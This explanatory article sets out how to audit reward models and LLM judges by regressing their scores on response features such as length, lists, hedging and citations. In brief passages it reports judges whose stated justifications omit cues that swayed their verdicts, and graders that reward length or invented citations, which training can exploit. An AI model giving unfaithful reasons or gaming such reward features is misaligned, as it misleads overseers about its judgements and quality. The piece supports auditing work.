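# Explaining reward scores by regression on features of the response

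## What a reward score is and what the regression asks of it

Regression on features of the response is a statistical method for describing how an automatic grader scores text. The grader is either a reward model or a judge. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. A judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to rate a response or to choose between two. Chatbot developers use these scores to train and rank their models, often without knowing why a given response received its score. To find out, an analyst collects a large batch of scored responses (the audit set), measures properties of each one, called features, such as its length or whether it contains a list, and fits an equation that predicts the score from those features.

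The answer matters in practice because a chatbot trained against a reward comes to do more of whatever raises that reward. If long answers score higher than short ones of the same quality, training will tend to make answers longer.

### From comparisons to a single number

Reward models learn from many comparisons, in each of which an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined an Anthropic dataset of 160,800 such pairs. A reward model is essentially a language model with the last layer, which predicted the next word, replaced. The new layer outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the network's internal activations.

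The Bradley-Terry formula links that number to the annotators' choices. Writing r_A and r_B for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The expression on the right is the logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being the annotator's choice. That chance rises to 73% if A's reward is one point higher, 88% if it is two points higher, and 95% if it is three points higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training as adjusting the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Each pair adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the preferred response scored one point higher than the other and 1.31 if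 it scored one point lower.

The Bradley-Terry formula comes from the ranking of players in games. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) asks why it should suit language models, where annotators compare any one response with very few others. The paper concludes that the formula is sound but not necessary, since for later training a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. A regression also depends on the spacing of the scores, because it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 5 to 6. A reward model that orders responses correctly could still get that spacing wrong.

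The formula uses only differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no probability, so training does not fix the level of the rewards for that prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this and concludes that a reward model is a proxy built from comparisons and should not be read as an absolute measure. Rewards for two responses to the same tax question can therefore be compared, but a reward of 3 for a poem and 1 for tax advice does not show that the poem is better.

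The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, that one number can summarise everything people like about a response, and that it doesn't matter which annotator made the comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and says they often fail in practice. If half the annotators like lists and half dislike them, the model still outputs a single reward for each response, and a regression on that reward will give lists a coefficient near zero.

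### Why the score comes without reasons

A reward model's output is a weighted sum of activations, none of which carries a label such as "accuracy" or "politeness". A judge's choice alone is hardly more informative. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 language-model judges which of two home-workout plans was better, and the judges split 8 to 11. When asked about particular qualities, all 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer found plan A more insightful. The overall verdicts alone would not have shown this agreement.

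A judge can write out its reasons, but they may leave out what affected its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairwise evaluation prompts contained planted cues about where a response came from, its date or its author's social group. Judges often changed their verdicts when a cue appeared and did not mention the cue in their justifications. An analyst who wants to know what affects a score therefore has to look at how scores vary across responses.

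### The equation

With one feature, such as length, regression fits a straight line to a plot of the responses' scores against their lengths. It chooses the line with the smallest total of squared vertical gaps to the points. The slope of this line is the coefficient of length, which is the change in score that goes with each extra unit of length. The same method works with several features. Each coefficient then gives the change in score that goes with one more unit of a feature while the other features in the equation stay fixed.

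For rewards and judges' ratings the equation is:

score = prompt effect + (coefficient 1 × feature 1) + (coefficient 2 × feature 2) + … + remainder

The prompt effect is a separate constant for each prompt. It absorbs whatever all the responses to that prompt have in common, including the arbitrary level that the Bradley-Terry formula does not determine. The remainder is the part of each score that the features do not explain.

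Revel and colleagues fitted this equation to an open-source reward model, using yes-or-no features that a language model had assigned to each text. The coefficient for harmlessness was 2.09, which means that a text labelled "harmless" had a reward 2.09 points higher than one without the label, other features equal. This is a sizeable difference, since the rewards ran from −8.5 to 6.2.

Explained variance, or R squared, measures how well the whole equation predicts the scores. It is the fraction of the scores' variance (their average squared distance from the mean) that the fitted features reproduce, and it ranges from 0 if the features don't help predict the scores to 1 if they predict every score exactly. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* provides a comparison with human graders. It fitted such equations to the ratings that general practitioners in Ireland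 gave patients with chronic low back pain, and R squared averaged 0.78 for ratings of case severity and 0.71 for ratings of the risk of future disability.

### A running example

A simulated grader makes the rest easier to follow, because its true weights are no secret. Each response has a length L, a quantity of lists B, and a substance Q, meaning how much of what the prompt asked for the response correctly covers. A program can count words and lists. Substance is hard to measure, and an analyst may have to do without it. The score is:

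score = 0.2 L + 0.1 B + 0.6 Q + noise

All the variables are standardised within prompt, so each value is a distance from the average for its prompt, measured in standard deviations (the typical distance). For example, L = 1 describes a response one standard deviation longer than average for its prompt. Standardising also removes the prompt effect. The noise has variance 0.414 and covers everything else in a response that affects the score.

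| | True weight | Correlation with L | Correlation with B | Correlation with Q | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length L | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Lists B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| Substance Q | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.73 |

The weights and correlations determine how much variance the features contribute to the score. The squared weights sum to 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.41. Because the features are positively correlated, each pair adds twice the product of its two weights and its correlation: 0.02 for length and lists, 0.12 for length and substance, and 0.036 for lists and substance. The features therefore contribute 0.586 and the noise 0.414, for a total variance of 1. An analyst who measured all three features would find an R squared of 0.586.

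Length has a true weight of 0.2 but a correlation of 0.55 with the score. The correlation is higher because long responses in this audit set also tend to have more lists and more substance, which the grader rewards. Substance is a confounder because it varies with length and also affects the score, so a regression on length alone attributes the effect of substance to length.

A mediator is a variable through which a feature, or the identity of the model that wrote the response, affects the score. If one chatbot gets higher rewards than another partly because it writes longer answers, length is a mediator between the choice of chatbot and the reward. Holding length fixed removes that part of the difference, which is appropriate for comparing the chatbots at equal length but not for explaining the whole gap. The regression output doesn't show whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator,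 so the analyst has to know, or assume, how the responses were produced.

### Three questions for one equation

People use the same fitted equation to answer three different questions, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The coefficients directly show which features go with high scores in this audit set. In the example, a response one standard deviation longer than another scores 0.55 higher on average, and 0.2 higher if the two match in lists and substance. Both figures correctly describe the same data. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) fits an equation of this form to people's ratings of chatbot answers and accordingly calls its coefficients conditional associations.

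Another question is how much of the variation in scores each feature accounts for. Length by itself accounts for 0.55 squared, or about 30%, of the variance. But much of that 30% could equally be credited to substance, since the two overlap, so the answer depends on how the overlap is divided. It also depends on how much the feature varies. If all the responses to a prompt in an audit set had nearly the same length, length would account for almost none of the variance, even if its coefficient stayed at 0.2. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for relying on the coefficient instead, because it gives the expected change in a rating per unit of a cue and does not shift when the correlations among cues shift. The coefficient should therefore carry over from one set of cases to another, but only if the equation contains the cues that matter. If substance is left out,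 the coefficient of length changes with the correlation between length and substance.

The remaining question is how the score would change if someone changed one feature and left the rest of the response alone. This is usually what a developer wants to know, but the audit set is not enough to answer it. An analyst can describe which scores go with which features, and can divide up the variance given a rule for overlaps, without a theory of how the grader works. To read a coefficient as the effect of a change, the analyst must assume that the equation includes everything that varies with the feature and affects the score, and that it has the right form, for example that fifty extra words add as much to a short reply as to a long one.

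"Changing one feature" also needs a precise definition. Padding a response with empty sentences raises L without changing Q, and in the example the score rises by 0.2 per standard deviation of L. Telling the writer to produce a longer answer will probably add substance too, in which case the score rises by more. To measure the effect of padding, the analyst should hold substance fixed because it is a confounder. But substance is a mediator when the change is the instruction, so holding it fixed would hide part of the effect.

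An analyst of rewards has some advantages over most users of regression. The score cannot have influenced the text, unless someone used scores to select the responses or to train the model that wrote them. The analyst can also experiment on the grader by editing a response and scoring it again, which is the idea behind controlled pairs.

### Earlier work on human judges

Psychologists faced the same problem with human experts long before reward models existed. Egon Brunswik's lens model describes a judge who cannot observe something and has to infer it from cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives the example of physicians who estimated from biopsy slides how long patients with Hodgkin's disease would survive. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, date judgement analysis from a 1955 article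 in which Kenneth Hammond applied the lens model to clinical psychologists. The usual procedure is to give one judge many cases, record the cues in each, and regress the judgements on the cues. It is also called policy capturing, a term that a note on the Brunswik Society's website (2022) traces to informal discussions at a US Air Force personnel laboratory.

When the truth is known, such as how many months a patient survived, a second regression, of the truth on the same cues, gives the weights the judge should have used. The judge's accuracy is then roughly the product of three correlations: how well the cues predict the truth, how well they predict the judgements, and how closely the two regressions' predictions agree. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results from 259 task settings and found that these correlations averaged 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81,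 and accuracy averaged 0.55. The full formula adds a term for the correlation between the two regressions' residuals, which can differ from zero when judges use information the investigators did not record or use a cue nonlinearly. Substance in a response that the features do not measure would also contribute to this term.

*Represented but misread* (2026) applies the full formula to language models, which had to judge the authorship of 300 short chat messages. Most of the post-trained models weighted the cues in the opposite direction to their real validity, with agreement between the two equations as low as −0.61. An audit of reward scores can usually fit only the judge's equation, because the true quality of each response is not known.

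The remainder also means something different for a machine than for a person. Doherty and colleagues treat the unexplained part of a person's judgements as inconsistency, since people rate the same case differently on different days. A reward model ordinarily gives the same text the same score every time, so its remainder comes from features the analyst did not measure or from an equation of the wrong form. For model judges, the remainder can also include inconsistency, because their answers can vary from run to run.

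Researchers in neither tradition treat the regression weights as a description of how the judge works internally. Doherty and colleagues write that a fitted model can be useful without matching the mental operations behind the judgement. Cao and colleagues similarly say that the regression weights for their language-model judges describe behaviour, not internal computation.

When the judge is a person, asking for the weights directly only partly works. In a study of faculty salaries that Doherty and colleagues recount, 40 judges assigned salaries to profiles and also stated how much weight they gave to each factor. For all 40, the regression weights predicted new salary assignments better than the stated weights did. But in another study, 7 of 11 students picked out their own regression weights from a table of 40 people's, far better than chance, so they had some knowledge of their policies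 that they could not put into numbers.

Researchers still disagree about how large the gap is between stated and recovered weights. In *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights*, John and Edwards (1978) objected that newer research had not confirmed the low opinion of stated weights. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) had people choose between hypothetical schools and found average correlations between stated and recovered weights of 0.34 to 0.54. Simulated choosers who followed their stated weights exactly reached only 0.79, so part of the shortfall is measurement error. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) report average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 for choices of homes and films. They attribute the older results partly to the assumption that everyone weighs all the attributes,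 which fitted only 40% of their participants. Many of the others looked at a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only slightly, to between 0.52 and 0.82.

Language models report their own weights about as accurately as people did in the studies that found people less accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between different condos, different refrigerators and so on, using random weights that never appeared in the training text. They then asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with those that a regression recovered from the models' choices. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised this to about 0.75. A reward model can't report its weights this way because it outputs only a number.

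## Choosing and annotating the features

### Which features to include

An audit usually starts from a suspicion, for example that a reward model scores responses too highly for length or bullet points. The regression should include the suspected features and also the qualities that the score is supposed to reward. Revel and colleagues call these qualities target features and all other features spoiler features. The reward model they audited was meant to favour helpful and harmless text, so the targets were helpfulness and harmlessness. The 17 spoilers included eloquence, positive sentiment and whether the assistant posed as a human.

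Leaving out the targets distorts the other estimates. In the running example, an analyst who measures length and lists but not substance gets coefficients of 0.48 and 0.14 instead of the true 0.2 and 0.1. The length coefficient includes part of the effect of substance, so the audit would report a length bias more than twice the real one.

A feature also has to vary among responses to the same prompt, because the prompt effect absorbs anything they share. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured 84 features in two preference datasets. A single model had written all the responses in one dataset, and behaviours such as refusing differed so rarely between two responses that their importance was hard to estimate. Rare features are still worth keeping if the audit set is large. Chen and colleagues first planned to require variation in 80% of conversations,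 then realised that this made no sense for sparse markers and required it in 1,000 conversations instead.

The analyst should settle the list of features before looking at any scores, since someone who tries enough features will find one that fits by chance. The analyst can read the responses first. Chen and colleagues had planned to measure fluency with a readability formula, but they found that many responses broke off mid-sentence or repeated themselves, so they counted those defects instead. They made the change before examining any ratings.

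### Counting and labelling

A program can measure some features directly from the text, such as the number of words or of lines that begin with a bullet. This takes very little computation and gives the same result every time, and anyone can inspect the rule. But the rule responds only to the form of the text. For example, Chen and colleagues counted validation phrases such as "great question" and "you are right". These phrases are a fair sign of flattery, but "you are right" is flattery only if the user is wrong, and the list also includes "you are welcome", which is usually just polite.

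Analysts usually use a language model to label features that depend on meaning. Verhoeven and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to label three forms of sycophancy, including accepting the user's framing of a question without challenge. A word list could not detect this, because the label depends on what the user said. Labelling also works at scale. Revel and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo label 321,600 texts, and only five came back in the wrong format. However, the analyst no longer has a fixed, visible rule. The labels depend on the model and the wording of its instructions, and errors may correlate with other features, for example if the model tends to label long answers as helpful.

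Measuring substance nearly always requires labels. A single question ("is this response helpful?") leaves the labeller to decide what helpfulness means. A more controlled method is to list, for each prompt, the points a good answer must contain, and have the labeller check whether each is present and correct. The share of points covered is then the measure of substance.

### Defining length, lists, hedging and citations

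**Length** is the number of words or tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads, often parts of words) in the response, not counting the prompt. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) defines a word as any unbroken run of characters between spaces. The choice of unit hardly matters for English prose, but word counts work badly for computer code and for languages such as Chinese that don't put spaces between words, and token counts depend on which model's tokens are counted. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, 12.9% of responses ended mid-sentence because they hit a length limit. These responses were both cut off and long for the model that wrote them, so truncation should be a separate feature.

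**Lists** are easy to find when the response uses Markdown, the plain-text formatting that chatbots produce. Wang and colleagues count lines that start with a hyphen, an asterisk, a bullet character or a number followed by a full stop. They count headings separately, as lines that start with one to four hash signs and a space. A rule for bullets should also require a space after the marker, because a line that opens with bold text also starts with an asterisk. Chen and colleagues sum list lines, headings and bold lines into one feature. The sum is less often zero, which helps in a small audit set, but if a grader rewards lists and penalizes headings, the two effects partly cancel and the analyst won't see either.

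**Hedging** covers several behaviours that should be separate features: expressing doubt about a claim ("perhaps", "might"), warning the reader ("consult a doctor") and declining to answer ("I cannot help with that"). Chen and colleagues keep one list of caution phrases and another of refusals and disclaimers. Even a careful list matches words regardless of their meaning. Their caution list includes "risk", so an answer that calls an investment "risk-free" counts as cautious.

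Warranted caveats are harder to deal with. "Ask a pharmacist before combining these" is essential in an answer about two drugs that interact and pointless in an answer about salt and pepper, but a word list counts it in both cases. If a grader rewards necessary caveats and penalises needless ones, the coefficient of the total count could be close to zero, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that caveats don't matter. The analyst can instead ask the labeller whether the response contains a caveat and, if so, whether leaving it out would make the response misleading or unsafe, then enter needed and needless caveats in the regression as separate features.

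Admissions of ignorance raise the same problem. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes a reward model that scored "I don't know" below an irrelevant joke as a response to a question about the capital of France. A low score is reasonable because the answer is well known. The audit set must also include questions that nobody can answer, labelled as such, to test whether the model penalises honesty.

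**Citations** have recognisable forms, such as web addresses, bracketed numbers, or an author's name with a year, but a pattern that finds these forms will also find invented citations. Checking whether a source exists takes a search, and checking whether it supports the claim takes reading it. A reward model cannot look anything up, so a real citation and a plausible fake will affect its score in the same way unless it learned about the source in training. The count of citation forms is therefore the right feature for explaining the score. Whether the sources exist and support the claims belongs in the measure of substance. Responses with invented sources probably contain other errors, and without a measure of those errors the citation coefficient would include their effect.

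The same blog post suggests that form alone can matter. The reward model it examined gave lower rewards to text with web addresses, and the internal features behind this responded to pieces of an address, such as "https" and the slashes. A reader then searched the training data and found 940 pairs in which only the rejected response contained "https://" and 199 in which only the preferred one did.

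### Choosing a scale

The same hedges give different numbers on different scales, as the table shows for three invented responses. The logarithms are natural, with 1 added to the count because zero has no logarithm.

| Response | Hedges | Log (1 + hedges) | Hedges per 100 words | Any hedge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 words | 2 | 1.10 | 2.0 | yes |
| B: 400 words | 8 | 2.20 | 2.0 | yes |
| C: 400 words | 2 | 1.10 | 0.5 | yes |

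B has four times as many hedges as A only because it is four times as long, and the rate per 100 words is the same for both. Across a whole audit set, the raw count therefore rises with length even if every writer hedges at the same rate. Researchers who create their own responses can design them to avoid this problem. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) had language models write pairs of harmful and sound advice, and matched the two for length and hedging.

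Rates can also mislead. In the three-word reply "Perhaps next week", a single hedge gives a rate of 33 per 100 words. And if a grader reacts to one prominent caveat at the top of an answer, the caveat may have the same effect in a 400-word answer as in a 100-word one, even though its rate is three quarters lower. A yes/no flag then describes the grader's behavior better.

The choice between counts and rates also changes the meaning of the length coefficient. Suppose the equation contains the logarithms of the word count W and the hedge count H, with coefficients a and b. Because log(H/W) = log H − log W, the equation can be rewritten:

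a log W + b log H = (a + b) log W + b log(H/W)

Both versions predict the same scores, and the hedging coefficient is b in both. But the length coefficient is a when the regression uses the number of hedges and a + b when it uses the hedging rate. If a is 0.3 and b is −0.1, one analyst reports 0.3 for length and another reports 0.2, from the same data. The first analyst is comparing responses with the same number of hedges. The second is comparing responses that hedge at the same rate, so the longer response contains more hedges and loses some score for them. An analyst who reports a length coefficient should therefore say which scale the other features were on.

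A logarithm suits features for which the first few units matter most. With the logarithm of length, going from 50 to 100 words counts as much as going from 500 to 1,000. With log(1 + count), the first bullet point adds 0.69 and the eleventh adds 0.09. Chen and colleagues used logarithms for length, list markers and most of their phrase counts. To measure how much information a response contains, they used the number of numbers and capitalised words per 100 words. For three features, they also replaced values beyond the 1st or 99th percentile with the value at that percentile, so that a few extreme responses would not determine the slope.

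Yes/no flags suit labelling by a language model, because language models are often unreliable at grading by degree. Revel and colleagues tried scales from 1 to 3, found that GPT-4 Turbo did not apply them consistently, and switched to flags for nearly everything. But the flags for helpfulness and harmlessness then did not favour either response in 73% of their pairs. Two responses that both count as "helpful" can still differ a good deal in substance, and the regression will attribute that difference to whatever varies with it, such as eloquence. The best scale for a target is therefore the finest one that the labeller can apply reliably.

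When the score is a choice between two responses, each feature becomes a difference, such as the length of response A minus the length of response B. A flag becomes 1 if only A has the feature, −1 if only B has it, and 0 if both or neither do. If lengths are converted to logarithms, the difference depends only on their ratio, so 200 words against 100 counts the same as 1,000 against 500. Wang and colleagues and Verhoeven and colleagues subtract the rejected response from the chosen one, which is convenient for describing a dataset. A regression that predicts the choice needs the responses ordered independently of the outcome, because if the chosen response always came first, there would be nothing to predict.

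### Checking the measurements

The basic check is to have people label a sample of texts without seeing the automatic labels. The sample has to include unflagged texts so that the coder can find cases the rule missed. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really have the feature, and recall is the share of texts with the feature that the rule flags. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers in people's written feedback, and an independent coder read 222 of the texts. About three quarters of the flags were correct (precision 0.77 for shorter and 0.75 for longer), but the rules found only about a fifth of the requests (recall 0.22 and 0.18), because people often ask indirectly, for example by wanting more examples.

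The percentage of labels on which two labellers agree can be misleading when a feature is rare. If 95% of responses contain no citation, a labeller who always answers "no" will agree with a careful human 95% of the time. The kappa statistic corrects for this, and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For the requests about length, the coder and an earlier AI-assisted labelling agreed on 96% of 142 judgements, with a kappa of 0.91. Agreement matters because random labelling errors generally shrink a feature's coefficient in the regression and shift part of its effect onto correlated features.

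Another check is to repeat the labelling with a different model. Revel and colleagues did this for 1% of their data with two small open models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The labels largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's on harmlessness and coherence, and somewhat less on helpfulness. Agreement was poor on sentiment and eloquence, in some cases no better than chance. The small models may have been worse at the task. But eloquence and sentiment were among the five features that most influenced reward in this audit, so two of its main results depend on labels that the other models did not reproduce. The instructions may partly explain the disagreement, since they defined an eloquent response as one that "is eloquent". They defined coherence more concretely, as having no logical errors and not contradicting earlier statements.

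Verhoeven and colleagues justify their labels mostly by the track record of their tools, which are standard text-processing software, published classifiers and labelling prompts from earlier studies. They admit that the emotion classifiers may often pick the wrong emotion on chatbot text, but argue that a regression only requires a classifier's output for anger to rise when there are signs of anger. This requirement is reasonable and weaker than correct classification, but only a sample of human labels can show whether a given classifier meets it.

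### When a language model explains a language model

Labeling features with a language model creates a circularity when the score also comes from a language model. In the extreme case, the same model rates the responses and labels them as helpful or unhelpful. The labels will predict the ratings very well, but only because the two tasks are almost the same. If the model overvalues length, that bias will affect both the labels and the ratings. The helpfulness label will then absorb much of the length bias, so the coefficient of length will shrink and the ratings will appear less biased than they are.

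Using a different model as the labeller removes the most direct form of the problem. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) used a Llama model to supply rewards in a training experiment and a GPT model to evaluate the results, and compared the GPT model's scores with those of three human annotators. But models from different companies learn from similar text and can share the same biases. Revel and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's labels with human annotators' choices. The labels matched the choices in 86% of pairs where the reward model had agreed with the annotators both before and after training on their choices, and in 34% of pairs where the reward model had disagreed both times. The two models were developed independently, so this overlap suggests shared bias, though annotator mistakes could also explain some of it. Either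 way, agreement between the labeller and the reward model is not evidence that the labels are right.

A comparison with human labels is more useful if it looks at where the labeller errs as well as how often. The analyst can sort the sample by length and check whether the labeller overstates helpfulness more for long responses than for short ones. If it does, the labels introduce a length bias into the regression, even if overall agreement is high. Narrow factual questions, such as whether a response gives the correct dose, are less prone to this bias than broad questions about quality.

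### When a feature does not measure what its name suggests

A program can count phrases perfectly and still not measure the quality the feature is named after. Chen and colleagues could test this because their data came from PRISM, a public dataset in which people also rated their chosen response on qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. The researchers had designed a text feature to stand in for each of seven such qualities. They measured how strongly each feature was associated with people's ratings of that quality, holding the other features fixed, in standard deviations of the rating per standard deviation of the feature.

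| Text feature | Quality it stands for | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence (few defects) | Fluency | 0.09 |
| Viewpoint phrases | Range of viewpoints | 0.08 |
| Numbers and capitalised words | Factuality | 0.01 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpfulness | 0.01 |
| Caution phrases | Safety | −0.01 |

Caution phrases had essentially no relation to perceived safety and almost none to people's overall ratings. The second result shows only that people did not reward these phrases, though an analyst who took the feature's name at face value might conclude that people don't care whether answers are safe. The safety ratings may partly explain the first result. They averaged 85 out of 100, the highest of the seven qualities, which left little room for differences, and none of the twelve text features had an association with safety stronger than 0.04.

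Features can also track qualities that nobody designed them for. Length had an association of 0.09 with perceived factuality, far more than the feature designed to measure factuality. Even when the researchers weighted all twelve features to predict each perceived quality, the predictions correlated at only 0.01 to 0.12 with the perceptions of people whose data were not used to set the weights. Text counts like these measure style adequately but can't replace a measure of substance. It is safer to name a feature after what the program counts ("caution phrases") than after the quality it is meant to capture ("safety").

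### Features learned from data

An analyst can also extract features from the responses instead of listing them in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active in any pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the two responses differ, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if those labels don't correlate with its activity. Across seven datasets, the remaining features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting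 human choices. They also revealed patterns that few people would have thought to list, such as annotators' dislike of answers that stressed sustainability when the question was unrelated to it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder inside a reward model and uses GPT-4o to describe the features. Short descriptions rarely capture everything that activates a feature, so Movva and colleagues advise reading examples before relying on a description. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. Learned features can extend the list of spoilers, but the analyst still has to measure substance separately.

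## Setting up and fitting the regression

Once the analyst has measured the features, the regression takes seven steps.

### Step 1: Collect several responses to each prompt

A prompt with only one response adds no information about the coefficients, because the prompt effect can fit its score exactly. Each response to a prompt after the first adds one independent comparison. With 4,000 scored responses, 1,000 prompts with four responses each give 3,000 comparisons, and 2,000 prompts with two each give 2,000. But the larger set of prompts covers more kinds of request, which may matter more than the lost comparisons if the grader behaves differently on different topics.

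The responses can come from one model, sampled repeatedly, or from several models. Sampling one model suits a developer who plans to train that model against the reward, because the training will be on responses like these. But one model's responses to a prompt tend to resemble each other, so rare features hardly vary. Using several models gives more variation and lets the analyst compare them, but they also differ in ability, and the features' coefficients may partly reflect those differences.

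The choice of audit set can change the coefficients considerably. In Chen and colleagues' data, up to four different models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and one standard deviation more length went with 5.56 more points on a 100-point rating scale. Later in the conversations, where people rated two samples from the same model, the figure was 1.84. Better models writing more can't be the whole explanation, because the equation for the opening prompts already adjusted for each model's average rating. Later turns also differ from opening ones in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using several models. Still, a coefficient from one kind of audit set may not hold in another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) treats coefficients as a joint property of the reward model, the features and the audit set, and advises researchers to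 state which audit set they chose.

### Step 2: Remove the prompt effects

Raw rewards for different prompts are not comparable, because training on comparisons does not fix their level. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much the level varies between prompts for six reward models on HelpSteer2, a public dataset of responses with human ratings. Differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance in rewards, but essentially none of the variance in people's helpfulness ratings.

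Prompt effects are also systematic. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) reports that linear models can predict a prompt's mean reward from an embedding of the prompt alone. If the prompts with low rewards are also the ones that call for long answers, a regression on raw rewards will blame the length. Four invented responses show how badly this can go wrong:

| Prompt | Words | Reward |
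|---|---|---|
| Quick question | 50 | 4.0 |
| Quick question | 100 | 4.5 |
| Essay request | 500 | 1.0 |
| Essay request | 550 | 1.5 |

For both prompts, a response that is 50 words longer scores 0.5 higher. But a single line fitted to all four points slopes downwards, by about 0.3 reward per 50 words. Lamparth and colleagues show that the coefficient from such a pooled regression is always a mixture of the slope within prompts and the slope across the prompts' averages. Only the slope within prompts matters for training a chatbot, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change which responses training favours.

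The analyst can remove the prompt effects in two ways. In a fixed-effects regression, the analyst subtracts the prompt's mean score and mean feature values from those of each response, then fits the equation to what is left. This gives the same coefficients as including a separate constant for every prompt. In a difference regression, the analyst subtracts one response's score and features from those of another response to the same prompt, then regresses the score differences on the feature differences.

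With two responses per prompt, the two methods give identical coefficients. Let the scores be s₁ and s₂, and let Δs = s₁ − s₂. The prompt's mean is (s₁ + s₂)/2, so after subtracting it the two scores become Δs/2 and −Δs/2. In the same way, a feature with difference Δx becomes Δx/2 and −Δx/2. For any coefficient b, the squared errors of the two responses then add up to:

[(Δs − bΔx)/2]² + [−(Δs − bΔx)/2]² = (Δs − bΔx)²/2

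The right-hand side is half the squared error of the difference regression. Halving the error for every prompt does not change which b makes the total smallest, so both methods choose the same b. The same argument works with several features. The difference regression must not include a constant, because the coefficients would then depend on which response the analyst listed first.

Revel and colleagues gave each pair its own constant. Regressing the difference between the pair's two rewards on the differences between their labels would have given the same coefficients.

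With more than two responses per prompt, a regression on all the pairwise differences still gives the same coefficients as fixed effects, as long as every prompt has the same number of responses. But four responses produce six differences that contain only three independent comparisons. Standard software would treat all six as independent and understate the uncertainty, so fixed effects are the safer choice.

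The prompt effects get in the way of explaining scores, but they can be useful for selecting responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled responses to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest rewards. When they subtracted an estimate of each prompt's mean reward before selecting, people's average helpfulness rating of the selected responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The raw reward levels therefore contained some information about quality, even in the three models trained only on pairwise comparisons.

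Finally, the analyst chooses units for the features and the reward. Chen and colleagues subtracted the prompt means from each feature and divided the result by its standard deviation, so that a coefficient gives the change in rating for a typical difference in that feature between responses to the same prompt. Eshuijs and colleagues also standardised the reward, which let them compare coefficients across training environments with different reward scales.

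### Step 3: Choose an equation that suits the score

For rewards, and for ratings on a fine scale such as 1 to 100, the usual choice is linear regression:

s = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + e

Here a is the prompt effect, the b's are the coefficients of the features x, and e is the remainder.

A rating from 1 to 5 fits this equation less well. The step from 4 to 5 may take a much bigger improvement than the step from 2 to 3, and a linear equation can predict impossible ratings such as 5.4. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use ordered logistic regression for judges' ratings. This model assumes that the grader has an underlying opinion on a continuous scale, which cutpoints divide into the available ratings. For each rating c except the highest:

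log [P(s ≤ c) / P(s > c)] = t_c − (a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The regression estimates the cutpoints t_c from the data along with the coefficients. For example, suppose a three-point scale has cutpoints at −1 and 2. If the sum in brackets is 0, a response has a 27% chance of being rated 1, a 61% chance of being rated 2 and a 12% chance of being rated 3. If the sum rises to 1, the chances become 12%, 61% and 27%. Unequal gaps between the cutpoints show that the steps on the rating scale are unequal.

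A common way to account for differences between prompts in this equation is a hierarchical model, which treats the prompt constants as draws from a single bell-shaped distribution. The equation also needs each feature's prompt mean, to keep differences between prompts from distorting the coefficients. Subtracting prompt means does not work for this equation, and estimating a separate constant for each prompt exaggerates the coefficients when there are only a few responses per prompt.

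Using an ordered model instead of linear regression may not change the conclusions. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear regression to nine judges' ratings on scales of three, five and seven points, then repeated the analysis with ordered logistic regression. Their main findings about which judges favoured their own writing stayed the same. Linear regression is a reasonable start, with an ordered model as a check.

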